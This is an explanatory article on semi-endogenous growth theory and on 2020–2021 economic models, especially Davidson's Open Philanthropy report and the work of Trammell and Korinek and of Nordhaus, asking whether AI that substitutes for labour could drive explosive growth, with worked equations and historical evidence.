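# Semi-endogenous growth theory and the case for AI-driven explosive growth, 2020–2021

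## What does semi-endogenous growth theory say drives growth?

Semi-endogenous growth theory is a branch of economics that traces rising living standards to research. Its central claim is that each percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last, so steady economic growth requires a growing number of researchers. Economists developed the theory in the 1990s to explain growth in the richest economies, where output per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up.

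In 2020 and 2021 a few researchers took growth models of this kind and asked what happens in them if AI can do people's work. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) surveyed the possible effects on output, wages and workers' share of income. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked whether gross world product (GWP), the world economy's total annual output, could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. At the time it was growing by about 3% a year.

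### Output, capital and technology

A growth model starts from a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common one is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the level of technology. Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that measured capital and labour don't explain. It therefore includes good management and measurement error as well as inventions. The exponent α is capital's weight. If competition means that machine owners and workers earn what the last machine and the last worker add to output, α is also the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek put that share at about a third across the developed world.

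Capital grows through investment and shrinks through wear:

K̇ = sY − mK

The dot means "change per year", s is the share of output that people save and invest, and m is the fraction of the capital stock that wears out each year (depreciation).

Saving alone can't keep a country growing for ever, because capital has diminishing returns. Suppose α = 1/3, A and L are fixed at 1, people save 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital settles at 8 and output at 2, where the year's investment of 0.4 only replaces the capital that wore out. If the saving rate doubles to 40%, capital rises to about 22.6, but output rises only to 2.83 before growth stops again. With a fixed number of workers, each new machine adds less output than the one before, yet wears out just as fast. Davidson remarks that the workers eventually have their hands full running the machines they already have.

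Long-run growth in output per person therefore has to come from A. In the formula above, with α = 1/3, TFP growth of 1% a year raises output per person by about 1.5% a year, because part of the extra output is invested in capital, which adds the other 0.5 percentage points.

### Why ideas differ from machines

Economists call a chemical formula non-rival because, unlike a lathe, it can be used in every factory at once. Paul Romer built his 1990 growth model around this property. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, an annotated list of his own work, the growth economist Charles Jones credits Romer with showing that non-rivalry ultimately explains the long rise in living standards.

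The reasoning rests on a thought experiment called the replication argument. If a firm builds an exact copy of its factory, with the same machines and as many equally skilled workers, output doubles. Both factories use the same design, so nobody has to invent the product again. Doubling capital and labour, the rival inputs, is therefore enough to double output. If technology doubles as well, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, it quadruples. Land can't be copied, but because technology (A) multiplies the whole formula, doubling everything except land still more than doubles output.

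Increasing returns make it hard to pay for research. If workers and machine owners each receive what they add at the margin, their pay uses up all output and leaves nothing for the inventor. Trammell and Korinek note that paying inventors for everything their work later adds would push total payments above total output. They cite an estimate by William Nordhaus that innovative firms keep only about 2% of the value they create. In Romer's model, firms fund research because each new design gives its owner some monopoly power. Trammell and Korinek instead assume a government that taxes everyone and hires the researchers.

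### Where technology comes from

An input is endogenous if the model explains how it changes over time, and exogenous if the modeller supplies its values from outside. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, capital is endogenous and technology (A) is exogenous, rising at a constant rate that the model doesn't explain. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as technology "falling from the sky". Treating technology as exogenous is still the usual practice in long-range forecasting. Davidson looked at papers that project GWP to 2100 and found that most assume technology grows exponentially at a constant rate, and all take labour from outside the model, often from United Nations population projections. Such models can extend the 2% trend but can't explain it.

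Romer's model is an attempt to explain how technology grows. In his equation, new technology per year equals a constant times the number of researchers times the existing level of technology. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag et al., 2026) presents this equation as the starting point of the modern literature. Dividing both sides by the existing level of technology shows that technology's growth rate equals the constant times the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Economists call a model fully endogenous when growth can continue like this without being driven by anything outside the model.

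Rich countries multiplied their researchers, but their growth rates did not rise. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this contradicts the "scale effect" in Romer's model and others like it, in which more researchers produce faster growth. His companion article, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), tested the broader prediction that permanent changes in policy permanently change growth. If that were true, US growth should have shifted permanently at some point, because so much else in the economy did. Jones found no large persistent changes in US growth rates. A fully endogenous model is consistent with that finding only if its growth drivers never changed, or if their changes happened to cancel out. Many models fail this test, including "AK" models, in which output is proportional to capital and the saving rate alone determines the growth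 rate.

Jones kept deliberate research as the source of growth, which is the endogenous part of his model, but dropped Romer's assumption that discoveries rise in exact proportion to existing technology. The long-run growth rate now depends on how fast the population grows, which the model takes as given, hence "semi". In Romer's model, a research subsidy raises the growth rate permanently. Le Van and colleagues show, in a current version of the semi-endogenous model, that more saving or a larger research sector makes the economy permanently richer and may speed up growth for a long while, but the long-run growth rate ends up where it was.

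### The research equation

The equation at the centre of the theory, in the general form that later authors use, is

Ȧ = δ · L_A^λ · A^φ

L_A is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster technology advances when research effort rises. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries per year if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

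The exponent φ (phi) measures how the existing level of technology affects the pace of new discovery. Romer's model sets both φ and λ to 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, old discoveries help researchers make new ones, though less than proportionally. If φ is negative, old discoveries make new ones harder on balance, presumably because the easy discoveries were made first; Trammell and Korinek call this "fishing out". If φ is above 1, even a constant number of researchers would drive technology to infinity in a finite time. Trammell and Korinek infer that φ has been below 1, because the number of researchers has grown for a very long time while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen.

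Steady growth follows from the equation in two steps. Divide by A to get the growth rate of technology, g:

g = δ · L_A^λ · A^(φ−1)

For g to stay constant, the right-hand side must stay constant. Let the number of researchers grow at rate n. Then L_A^λ grows at rate λn, while A^(φ−1) changes at rate (φ−1)g, which is negative when φ is below 1. The two must cancel, so λn + (φ−1)g = 0, and therefore

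g = λn / (1−φ)

An economy that starts off its balanced growth path drifts back to it. Growth slows when technology is ahead of the path, because further gains are harder than usual, and picks up when technology is behind, because they are easier.

Numbers help here. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, supply the estimate that most of the AI literature relies on, and for the US economy as a whole it comes to φ = −2.1 with λ set to 1. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. Then technology grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3% a year. With a capital weight of one third, that means growth of about 1.9% a year in output per person, close to what the United States has seen. (The match is no independent confirmation, as the estimate itself comes from US growth data.)

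The formula for g includes neither the constant δ nor the size of the research staff. If the research staff doubles once and n is unchanged afterwards, technology ends up about 25% higher than it would have been, but growth ends up at the same 1.3%.

If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still advances, but ever more slowly. On these numbers, the growth rate halves within 25 years and falls to a quarter of its initial level after 75. The cumulative research needed to reach a technology level A rises as A^3.1, so each doubling of A takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as much research as the previous one. A constant staff that needed 50 years for one doubling would need about 430 for the next.

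The share of people who work in research cannot rise forever, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population. If the population grows 1% a year, the formula gives technology growth of about 0.3% a year. Jones argues that US growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because of rising education, a better allocation of talent and a growing research share, all of which must eventually level off. In 2014, he and John Fernald estimated that such temporary sources may account for up to 75% of growth over the preceding half-century. Davidson therefore treats stagnation as a highly plausible outcome for this century, alongside explosive growth.

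### What Bloom and colleagues measured

Much depends on the estimate φ = −2.1, which relies on proxies because nobody can count ideas across a whole economy. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) measures the output of research as TFP growth in the United States, decade by decade from the 1930s. The growth data come from official statistics for the private business sector since 1950 and from the economist Robert Gordon's series before that. The appendix measures research input as national investment in intellectual property, which includes research and development (R&D), divided by the wage of high-skilled workers. This converts dollars into an "effective number of researchers".

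Research productivity is TFP growth per effective researcher, and it has fallen steeply. In the baseline estimate, it falls by about 3.1% for each 1% rise in the level of technology, A. With λ = 1, that figure equals 1−φ, so φ is −2.1.

The estimate φ = −2.1 holds only if λ = 1, because the data on growth and research effort determine the ratio λ/(1−φ) but not λ and φ separately. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, quote this ratio, in different symbols, as about 0.32. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, with λ = 0.5 for example, the same data imply φ of about −0.55. The forecast of 1.3% growth does not change, since it uses only the ratio. But a constant staff would need only about 2.9 times as long for each successive doubling, instead of 8.6 times.

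The estimate also depends on the wage series. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, in which case the graduate wage understates the cost of a researcher of constant quality, and research effort appears to have grown more than it did. As a rough correction, Bloom and colleagues added one percentage point a year to wage growth, which lowered the estimate from 3.1 to 2.5. Using output per person in place of the wage lowered it to 2.6. These figures put φ at about −1.5 or −1.6. If the number of researchers grew by 4% a year, TFP would then grow by about 1.5% or 1.6% a year, and each doubling of TFP would take roughly six times the research of the last. The choice of research measure matters less, because a plain head count of US researchers tracks the spending series closely.

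The economy-wide figure of 3.1 also averages over very different fields. For Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips and the best-known case in the study, the corresponding figure is only 0.2, which means that each doubling took just 15% or so more research than the one before. Density has doubled so many times that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The figure for corn yields, with the wage correction, is between 3.8 and 6.4, while one of the two series for cotton shows research productivity rising. Using a single φ for all of technology is a convenience, and its value could shift if research moved towards different fields.

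A newer objection is to Bloom and colleagues' use of TFP growth as the measure of research output, which assumes that ideas turn into growth at a constant rate. Fort and colleagues tested separately how well research produces ideas and how well ideas produce growth. They matched US patents to census records of all private employers and found that patents per real dollar of R&D rose from 1977 onwards. When a firm raised its R&D spending by 1%, its patent grants rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% near the end. Patents also predicted growth in a firm's sales per worker as well as before, but the growth that patents do not account for fell. On this reading, ideas are as easy to find as before, and something else, perhaps regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms, is holding growth down.

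Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues admit, and the ideas that matter most for growth may never be patented. Still, their result is a reason for caution in applying the 0.32 elsewhere. The figure remains a fair summary of how much productivity growth the United States got for its growing research effort. But if part of the slowdown has nothing to do with the difficulty of research, the figure depends on more than research, and there is less reason to expect it to hold for a very different research workforce.

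Other evidence for the theory is decent but not decisive. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two studies in which semi-endogenous models fit recent data on output, productivity and research better than rival models do. They also give some weight to theories that treat institutions as the main driver of growth, in which adding researchers or workers alone would achieve less.

### How far capital can stand in for labour

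Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if the inputs rise when output rises. Davidson calls such inputs "accumulable". Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Technology is accumulable to the extent that a richer economy pays for more research. Labour was accumulable for most of history, because people had more children when output rose, but in today's rich countries they don't. According to Davidson, capital and technology without labour have not been enough to produce increasing returns.

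Computers are capital, so firms can use output to build more of them. If AI let computers do everything workers do, the economy could in effect accumulate labour too. How close a technology comes to this depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. If the cost of machines falls by 1% relative to wages, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by σ%. Left and right shoes have σ = 0, because nobody buys extra left shoes however cheap they become. Perfect substitutes have an infinite σ, and buyers take whichever is cheaper.

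The standard formula with a constant σ is

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. Fix labour at 1, leave technology out, and set capital's weight a to 0.4, so that output is 1 when capital is 1. Then let capital grow a hundredfold, and a hundredfold again:

| σ | Output at K = 100 | Output at K = 10,000 | Capital share at K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
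| 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.67 | under 1% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40 | 40% |
| 2 | 21 | about 1,650 | 87% |

With σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however many machines the economy has. Labour is the bottleneck, and because it is scarce, workers receive nearly all the income. With σ = 1, output has no ceiling, but each hundredfold rise in capital multiplies it by only 6.3. With σ = 2, output becomes nearly proportional to capital as capital grows, at about 0.16 units per unit of capital, so diminishing returns nearly disappear.

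Even then, capital alone may not sustain growth, because machines wear out. Suppose again that 5% of the capital stock wears out each year. At a saving rate of 20%, new investment approaches 3.2% of the capital stock a year, which is too little to replace what wears out, so growth stops. At a saving rate of 40%, it approaches 6.4%, and the economy can grow by about 1.4% a year indefinitely with no new technology and no new workers.

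Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ), across a variety of periods and settings, are well below 1. These estimates fit the history of growth only if technology has mainly made workers more productive. If capital had accumulated while workers' productivity stayed fixed, output per person would have hit a ceiling and capital's share of income would have fallen towards zero. Instead, that share has stayed at roughly a third.

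## Why did growth accelerate for centuries and then level off?

Many growth theorists think that the world economy sped up over thousands of years because labour was accumulable, meaning that more output led to more people. On this view, growth in the richest economies settled at about 2% a year once this link broke in the late 19th century. If so, AI that can do people's work would restore a condition under which growth used to accelerate.

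### Two records that disagree

In the long-run series that Davidson used, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At 0.03% the world economy takes about 2,300 years to double, at 0.3% about 230, and at 3% about 23. Economists call growth super-exponential when its percentage rate rises over time. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took some 6,400 years and the next about 500. Simply extending this pattern would give 30% growth within a few decades.

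By contrast, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate. In the United States it has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only major interruption, and by 2016 it was about 14 times its 1870 level. If that trend continues, growth will still be roughly 2% a year in 2100.

The two records measure different things. GWP growth also includes population growth and catch-up by poorer countries, so it kept rising well into the 20th century. Growth in the leading economies accelerated earlier. Davidson found clear acceleration in American, English and French data series that start in 1700, but hardly any in series that start in 1900.

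Davidson thinks the levelling-off looks more like a structural change than a pause caused by bad luck. Acceleration has paused before and then resumed. The world economy grew by a factor of only 1.7 between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and it did not grow at all between 1200 and 1400. But the current plateau in the leading economies' growth rates has lasted about 120 years, during which their output rose ten- to fifteenfold.

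### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for the acceleration is the ideas feedback loop, and Michael Kremer's 1993 model is a simple version of it. A bigger population contains more people who might think of a better plough. Every farmer can copy the design, so harvests rise everywhere. Larger harvests feed more people, who have more ideas. Kremer assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that population grows until income per person returns to a fixed low level, so progress increases the number of people but not their living standards.

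Output depends on technology, population and land:

Y = A · P^α · W^(1−α)

P is population and W is land, which is fixed, so set it to 1. Income per person, Y/P, stays at the Malthusian level ȳ. Putting Y = ȳP into the formula gives

A = ȳ · P^(1−α)

In other words, a larger population needs better technology to feed itself from the same land. Everyone is a potential inventor, so the research equation becomes Ȧ = δ · P^λ · A^φ. Divide it by A, then replace A with the expression in P:

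g = constant × P^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

Here g is the growth rate of technology, and population and output grow in fixed proportion to it. As population rises, growth speeds up if the exponent is positive, that is, if λ > (1−α)(1−φ). For φ below 1, this is the same as

α > 1 − λ/(1−φ)

The condition compares two effects of doubling the population. Twice as many people have ideas, which speeds up discovery, but technology must already have improved to feed them, which makes the next percentage gain harder to find. If land's exponent, 1−α, is one third, feeding twice the population requires technology that is 26% better (2^(1/3)). With Bloom and colleagues' φ of −2.1, the next percentage gain then takes 1.26^3.1, or about 2.05, times as much research. The doubled population does only twice as much research, so growth slows very slightly.

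On those numbers, the threshold for α is 1 − 1/3.1, or about 0.68. It depends only on the ratio λ/(1−φ), which the American data do determine, at 0.32, so the extent to which researchers duplicate each other's work doesn't affect it. Kremer took one third as a high-end figure for land's share of output, based on sharecropping contracts. That puts α at 0.67, just below the threshold. Davidson rounds the threshold to two thirds and calls the condition plausible, which is fair if one third is the high end. The table gives the factor by which each doubling of population multiplies the growth rate, with λ = 1. Charles Jones found that φ = 0.5 fits the last 10,000 years.

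| Land's exponent | φ = 0.5 | φ = −2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.78 | 0.98 |
| 1/4 | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| 1/10 | 1.93 | 1.61 |

The borderline case combines figures from different eras, a φ from 20th-century America and a land share from farm tenancies. If discovery was easier in the agrarian past, as Jones's estimate suggests, the loop could easily have accelerated growth even with land taking a third of output. By the 20th century farming was a small part of rich economies, so a land exponent nearer a tenth, which Davidson uses in another calculation, seems more appropriate. With that exponent, growth still accelerates even at φ = −2.1.

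Countries today share ideas, which can explain why populous ones don't grow faster than small ones. Jones remarked that Belgium's growth does not come mainly from ideas that Belgians invent. A fair test of whether larger populations speed up growth needs economies that can't learn from each other, and Kremer found five: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, which had lost contact with one another some 10,000 years ago. All five began with hunter-gatherers. By 1500 their technologies had diverged widely, and their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population.

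Five places would fall by chance into the order the theory predicts only once in 120 tries. The comparison fits the theory, but it can't separate the effect of population from that of other advantages of a large landmass. Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might alone explain why farming came late to Australia.

### How the loop broke

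Kremer's basic model can't describe the enormous rise in living standards in the modern world. Jones's 2001 model accounts for it by letting the number of children depend on income. When people are very poor, a rise in income lowers the death rate and leaves parents more time to raise children, so population growth rises. Once wages are high enough, parents choose to work more and have fewer children, and births fall faster than deaths, so population growth declines.

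In Jones's model, a small population makes few discoveries and grows very slowly for thousands of years. Eventually discoveries come fast enough to raise incomes, which raises population growth and brings more discoveries, so population, technology and income all accelerate. Once incomes are high enough that families have fewer children, growth in all three settles to a steady rate. The condition for the accelerating phase is nearly the same as Kremer's. The model fit the suddenness of the industrial revolution better when Jones also let institutions such as patents raise inventors' share of income. The steady growth at the end is partly an assumption, since Jones specifies a floor for population growth.

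In a 2000 model by Oded Galor and David Weil, parents have fewer children for a different reason. When technology changes quickly, education becomes more valuable, so parents raise fewer children and school them more. At first the extra schooling speeds up technology further, but eventually the smaller families slow it down. If growth is too fast, families shrink and growth slows, while if it is too slow, families get larger and growth recovers.

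Historians call the change in family size the demographic transition. Davidson dates it to about 1880, after which fertility in countries such as Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States fell while incomes kept rising. More output now led to richer and better-educated people instead of more people. Population still grew, but rising output was no longer the cause. This broke the feedback loop that had made growth accelerate.

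Another explanation is that discovery became harder. Jones's φ is 0.5 for the long run, while Bloom and colleagues' is −2.1 for the 20th century, and a drop that large might have stopped the acceleration even without a change in birth rates. Davidson tested this by changing one thing at a time in the models, and concluded that the demographic transition was responsible. If population still responds to output, growth accelerates even at φ = −2.1, provided land's exponent is below about a third. If population instead grows at a steady rate regardless of output, growth is only exponential at any φ below 1, including 0.5.

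This argument is persuasive for models in which only people do research. It is less persuasive when research also uses output, because growth can then still feed back into research through capital after it stops raising population. In a model by Davidson's colleague David Roodman, with a capital exponent of 0.4, steady population growth brings steady economic growth only if the parameter for diminishing returns to research is below −0.67. Estimates of that parameter are 0.2 using data going back to 10,000 BCE and −1.3 using data from the year 1000 onwards. At 0.2, the demographic transition alone would not have ended the acceleration. Davidson replies that 120 years without acceleration are strong evidence against a value that high today. He may well be right, but in that case research becoming harder may have contributed to the levelling off. He grants that it is reasonable to be unsure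 of the cause.

The old loop could not have produced 30% growth in any case. Children take up their parents' time, which limits how many a family can have. In Jones's model, this caps population growth, and therefore economic growth, even if rich parents still want large families. This limit would not apply to machines that do the work of people.

### A long climb or a single step?

Most papers on the very long run instead describe growth as slow until around the industrial revolution, when it jumped to a higher rate and stayed there. In Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 model, for example, technology improves at an assumed rate. At first production depends heavily on land, so each additional worker adds less output than the last. Once technology is good enough, firms find it profitable to switch to methods that need less land, and growth rises. This rise happens only once and doesn't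 depend on the size of the population.

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Davidson's report, proposed that the step could have been gradual, lasting from about 1500 to 1900. This fits the best-documented part of the record as well as the feedback loop does, since growth rose throughout those four centuries on either account. The dispute is over whether growth was already rising between 5000 BCE and 1500, which would favour the loop, or was flat, which would favour the step.

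The figures for those millennia are very poor. The first two values in the French income series that Davidson examined, for 10,000 BCE and 5000 BCE, are world averages. When Davidson fitted Roodman's model to GWP data ending in 1600, he found that growth was rising even in that period. Garfinkel studied the pre-industrial period at greater length and found very little evidence of a smooth rise. Davidson accepts that the true growth rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. He also notes that GWP fits the loop better than other measures. French income per person, for instance, seems to jump around 1800. Roodman's model, which relies on increasing returns, also underestimates growth around the industrial revolution.

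Davidson concludes that the feedback loop probably played an important part but was not the only cause, and says that he had little time to compare it with other mechanisms. The evidence seems to support no stronger conclusion, since five regions and a very uncertain data series give little basis for confidence about ten thousand years of growth.

Even if growth accelerated in a step, another step could follow. In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson described economic history as a series of steady growth rates, with jumps at the start of farming and at the industrial revolution. From the pattern of past jumps, he tentatively predicted another by 2100, after which the world economy would double every two weeks or faster. Davidson points out that two or three jumps are far too few to establish a pattern. Still, anyone who believes in past steps but rules out another has to explain why.

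If the step-change view is right and population growth did not speed up the economy in the past, then history is no evidence that a growing stock of AI workers would. The case for explosive growth would then rest on models of modern growth. Erdil and Besiroglu find the case persuasive even without the historical evidence.

### Why has growth been so steady?

The end of the feedback loop explains why growth stopped rising, but not why it then held at about 2% for over a century. Economists have found this steadiness surprisingly hard to explain.

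With a constant number of researchers, the research equation produces a constant rate of technology growth only if φ is exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition. If growth starts at 2% a year and φ is 1.1, it rises to 2.9% after 150 years, and technology becomes infinite after 500. If φ is 0.9, growth falls to 1.5% after 150 years and 1% after 500, and keeps falling towards zero.

There is no obvious reason why φ should be exactly 1. It combines two quite different effects, the help that old discoveries give researchers and the depletion of easy discoveries. Davidson says that expecting exactly 1 is like expecting an even match between a tennis player with a broken arm and one with a broken leg.

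Models without research also produce steady growth only under an exact condition. In Marvin Frankel's 1962 model, workers become more productive as capital per worker rises, and growth is steady only if doubling capital per worker exactly doubles their productivity. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, people who know twice as much must learn exactly twice as fast. Robert Solow said of models like Frankel's that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect the condition to hold. Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs some condition of this sort.

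Steady growth in the past also doesn't prove that φ is exactly 1. With φ at 0.99 or 1.01, growth would still be between 1.9% and 2.1% after 150 years, which nobody could tell apart from a constant 2%. Yet in the very long run, the economy would stagnate if φ were 0.99 and grow explosively if it were 1.01.

Some knife-edge assumptions are harmless because there is an independent reason to expect the exact value they require. For example, the replication argument gives a reason to expect that doubling capital and labour exactly doubles output.

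Semi-endogenous models avoid the problem by allowing any φ below 1. Growth is steady as long as the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, and a small change in φ only makes steady growth a little faster or slower. If φ drifts over time but stays between, say, −3 and 1, growth varies without collapsing or exploding. Le Van and colleagues found a theoretical exception in which existing knowledge makes discovery much harder and also goes out of date. The economy can then alternate between bursts of innovation and lulls. They offer this as a stress test and don't claim that real economies have such parameters.

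In a sense the knife-edge condition has moved to population, which must now grow exponentially. This assumption can be checked against census data, and population did grow roughly exponentially over the 20th century. Jones also gave a biological reason for it, which is that people reproduce in proportion to their number. The assumption works well enough for the past but looks doubtful for the future.

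Pietro Peretto offered another explanation for steady growth in *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020). In his model, spending on better technology inside firms has increasing returns, so growth would explode if the number of firms were fixed. But a growing economy attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly and slow the improvement of technology in each firm. Founders start new firms whenever it is profitable, so the market keeps growth steady. If Peretto is right, steady growth doesn't need a growing population.

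Davidson studied the model closely and was impressed but not convinced. It implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, but a few companies dominate industries such as search engines, chip-making and pharmaceuticals. It also implies that banning new firms would make output infinite in a finite time, which would mean that letting people start businesses severely holds back growth.

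Davidson also suspects a hidden knife-edge condition in Peretto's model. Each firm's fixed costs rise in exact proportion to its technology, and Peretto confirmed to him that growth would not be exponential if they rose with technology to the power 0.9. This may be one of the harmless cases, because with any other power, fixed costs might eventually make up all of a firm's costs or none of them. A review article judged that Peretto had solved the problem, but Davidson became only slightly more inclined to expect steady growth.

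He assigned a probability of about 75% to the semi-endogenous explanation, in which population growth has ultimately kept incomes rising at a steady rate. The main evidence against it is that population growth in the leading economies slowed during the 20th century while income growth did not. Defenders answer that temporary sources of growth made up the difference. Fernald and Jones attributed 58% of US growth since 1950 to the rising research share and another 20% to education. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because several trends have to offset the slowdown by about the right amount. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the theory implies a maximum long-run growth rate of around 3% a year, which is close to the historical rate, though this checks only the order of magnitude.

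Given how hard the competing theories are to tell apart, 75% seems high but defensible. The semi-endogenous theory explains steady growth with fewer coincidences than its rivals, but nobody has tested it in a period when research effort stopped growing.

### The forecast of slower growth

Such a period may be coming. When Davidson wrote, the United Nations expected population growth to slow sharply over the century. In 2019 it projected about 10.9 billion people in 2100. In its 2024 *World Population Prospects*, it instead projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline.

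Semi-endogenous theory predicts that this will slow income growth, as Jones concluded in *The End of Economic Growth?*, which first appeared in 2020. The slowdown can be large. In 2017, Peter Kruse-Andersen used a semi-endogenous model to project that income per person would grow by an average of 0.45% a year to 2100, even without allowing for slower population growth.

If the number of researchers keeps shrinking, the equations imply that growth fades towards zero. Suppose technology is growing by 1.3% a year when the number of researchers begins to fall by 1% a year, with φ = −2.1 and λ = 1. Each year brings fewer discoveries than the last, and their total is finite, so technology never rises more than about 68% above its starting level. With a capital weight of one third, output per person would level off at about 2.2 times its starting level.

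The slowdown could take a long time to arrive. Most people still don't work in research, so the share that does can rise for decades, and more countries can join those already at the frontier. Economies may also make better use of talent. Davidson cites an estimate that opening skilled occupations to people whom employers had shut out explains 20% to 40% of recent US growth in output per person. Birth rates might recover too. Davidson saw about a one-in-four chance that income per person in the leading economies will still be growing at 2% a year in 2100 even if population growth slows, perhaps through a mechanism that growth theorists have not yet identified.

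## How did the question move from a singularity to AI's substitutability for labour?

While growth theorists predicted a slowdown, some computer scientists expected growth to accelerate. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines still, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers called the result the singularity, a point after which technology would advance too fast for people to have any part in it. Their main evidence was the cost of computing, which fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2012.

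In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked what a singularity would mean for the economy. He pointed out that cheap computing need not raise growth, because information can't replace food, and most production still needs workers, energy and materials. Growth depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs, which Nordhaus called the key question for the singularity.

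Whether growth accelerates depends on more than how capable machines become. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a computer scientist and economist, expected computers to be able to do anything a person can, yet he predicted that productivity growth would not speed up much. He assumed that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant. Nordhaus thought this assumption was a mistake, and he modelled what happens when the share rises.

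### Nordhaus's model

The model has two inputs. One is information capital, meaning computers, software and the like. The other is everything else, including ordinary machines, which Nordhaus lumps together as labour. Output is

Y = F(A·K, L)

K is information capital and L is labour. Technology, A, multiplies only capital, so progress makes computers better and leaves workers as they were. Technology improves at a constant rate h, labour grows at a constant rate n, and people invest a fixed share of output in new capital. The growth rate of output is then a weighted average:

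g_Y = α·(h + g_K) + (1−α)·n

Here g_K is the growth rate of capital and α is capital's share of income. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how α changes as computers improve. If σ is below 1, firms spend a shrinking share of their budgets on computers, because they save more from lower prices than they spend on extra machines. If σ is above 1, they buy so much more computing that its share of their spending rises.

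| σ | Capital's share in the long run | Growth of output per person in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| Exactly 1 | Constant | Constant (5% a year if α = 1/3 and h = 10%) |
| Above 1 | Rises towards 1 | Rises without limit |

When σ is above 1 and capital's share is already close to 1, growth keeps rising because output is proportional to A·K, so each unit of capital produces more every year. Suppose a unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output, people invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and technology grows at a rate h of 10% a year. New investment is then 6% of the capital stock, so capital grows by 1% and output by 11%. After seven years technology has doubled, new investment is 12% of the capital stock and output grows by 17%. Output growth reaches 29% after 14 years and 53% after 21.

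According to *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, growth accelerates in this case even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Better computers produce more output, part of which pays for more computers, and labour no longer limits the process.

Nordhaus simulated the model with constant labour, h at 10% and σ at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year, his definition of a singularity, when capital's share reached about 80%. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year. Workers' share of income shrank towards zero, but total income grew so fast that their pay still rose.

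Consumers can also substitute information for other things. Suppose an economy makes information, with productivity growth of 10% a year, and handicrafts, with none. If people spend a growing share of their income on information as its price falls, overall growth speeds up. But it can only approach 10%, the rate in the faster sector, which is half the growth rate Nordhaus counted as a singularity. The growth rate can rise without limit only if capital helps to produce more capital.

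In his conclusion, Nordhaus wrote that a singularity would require AI to cover all human activities, including reading bedtime stories and changing flat tyres, but his model requires less. With σ at 1.25 and capital's weight at 0.4 in the standard formula, an economy with one unit each of capital and labour would need about 98 units of capital to produce as much without any workers. Machines can therefore be very poor replacements for people at first, provided enough of them can do the job. Technology improving at 10% a year would alone make up a 98-fold difference in just under 50 years.

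The simulation shows what follows if σ is above 1, but it doesn't establish whether σ is above 1. In the paper, which was published in a journal in 2021, Nordhaus also compared the model's predictions with US data and concluded that the singularity was not near.

### Unlimited growth and infinite output

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), first circulated in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began with textile looms and steam engines. They also distinguished two ideas that had both been called a "singularity". Trammell and Korinek adopted the distinction, using the terms Type I and Type II growth explosions. The growth rate in a Type I explosion rises without bound but is finite on every date, while a Type II explosion brings infinite output on a particular date.

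Nordhaus's model produces a Type I explosion. Technology improves by 10% a year however large the economy gets, so although growth eventually becomes extremely fast, output is finite in every year.

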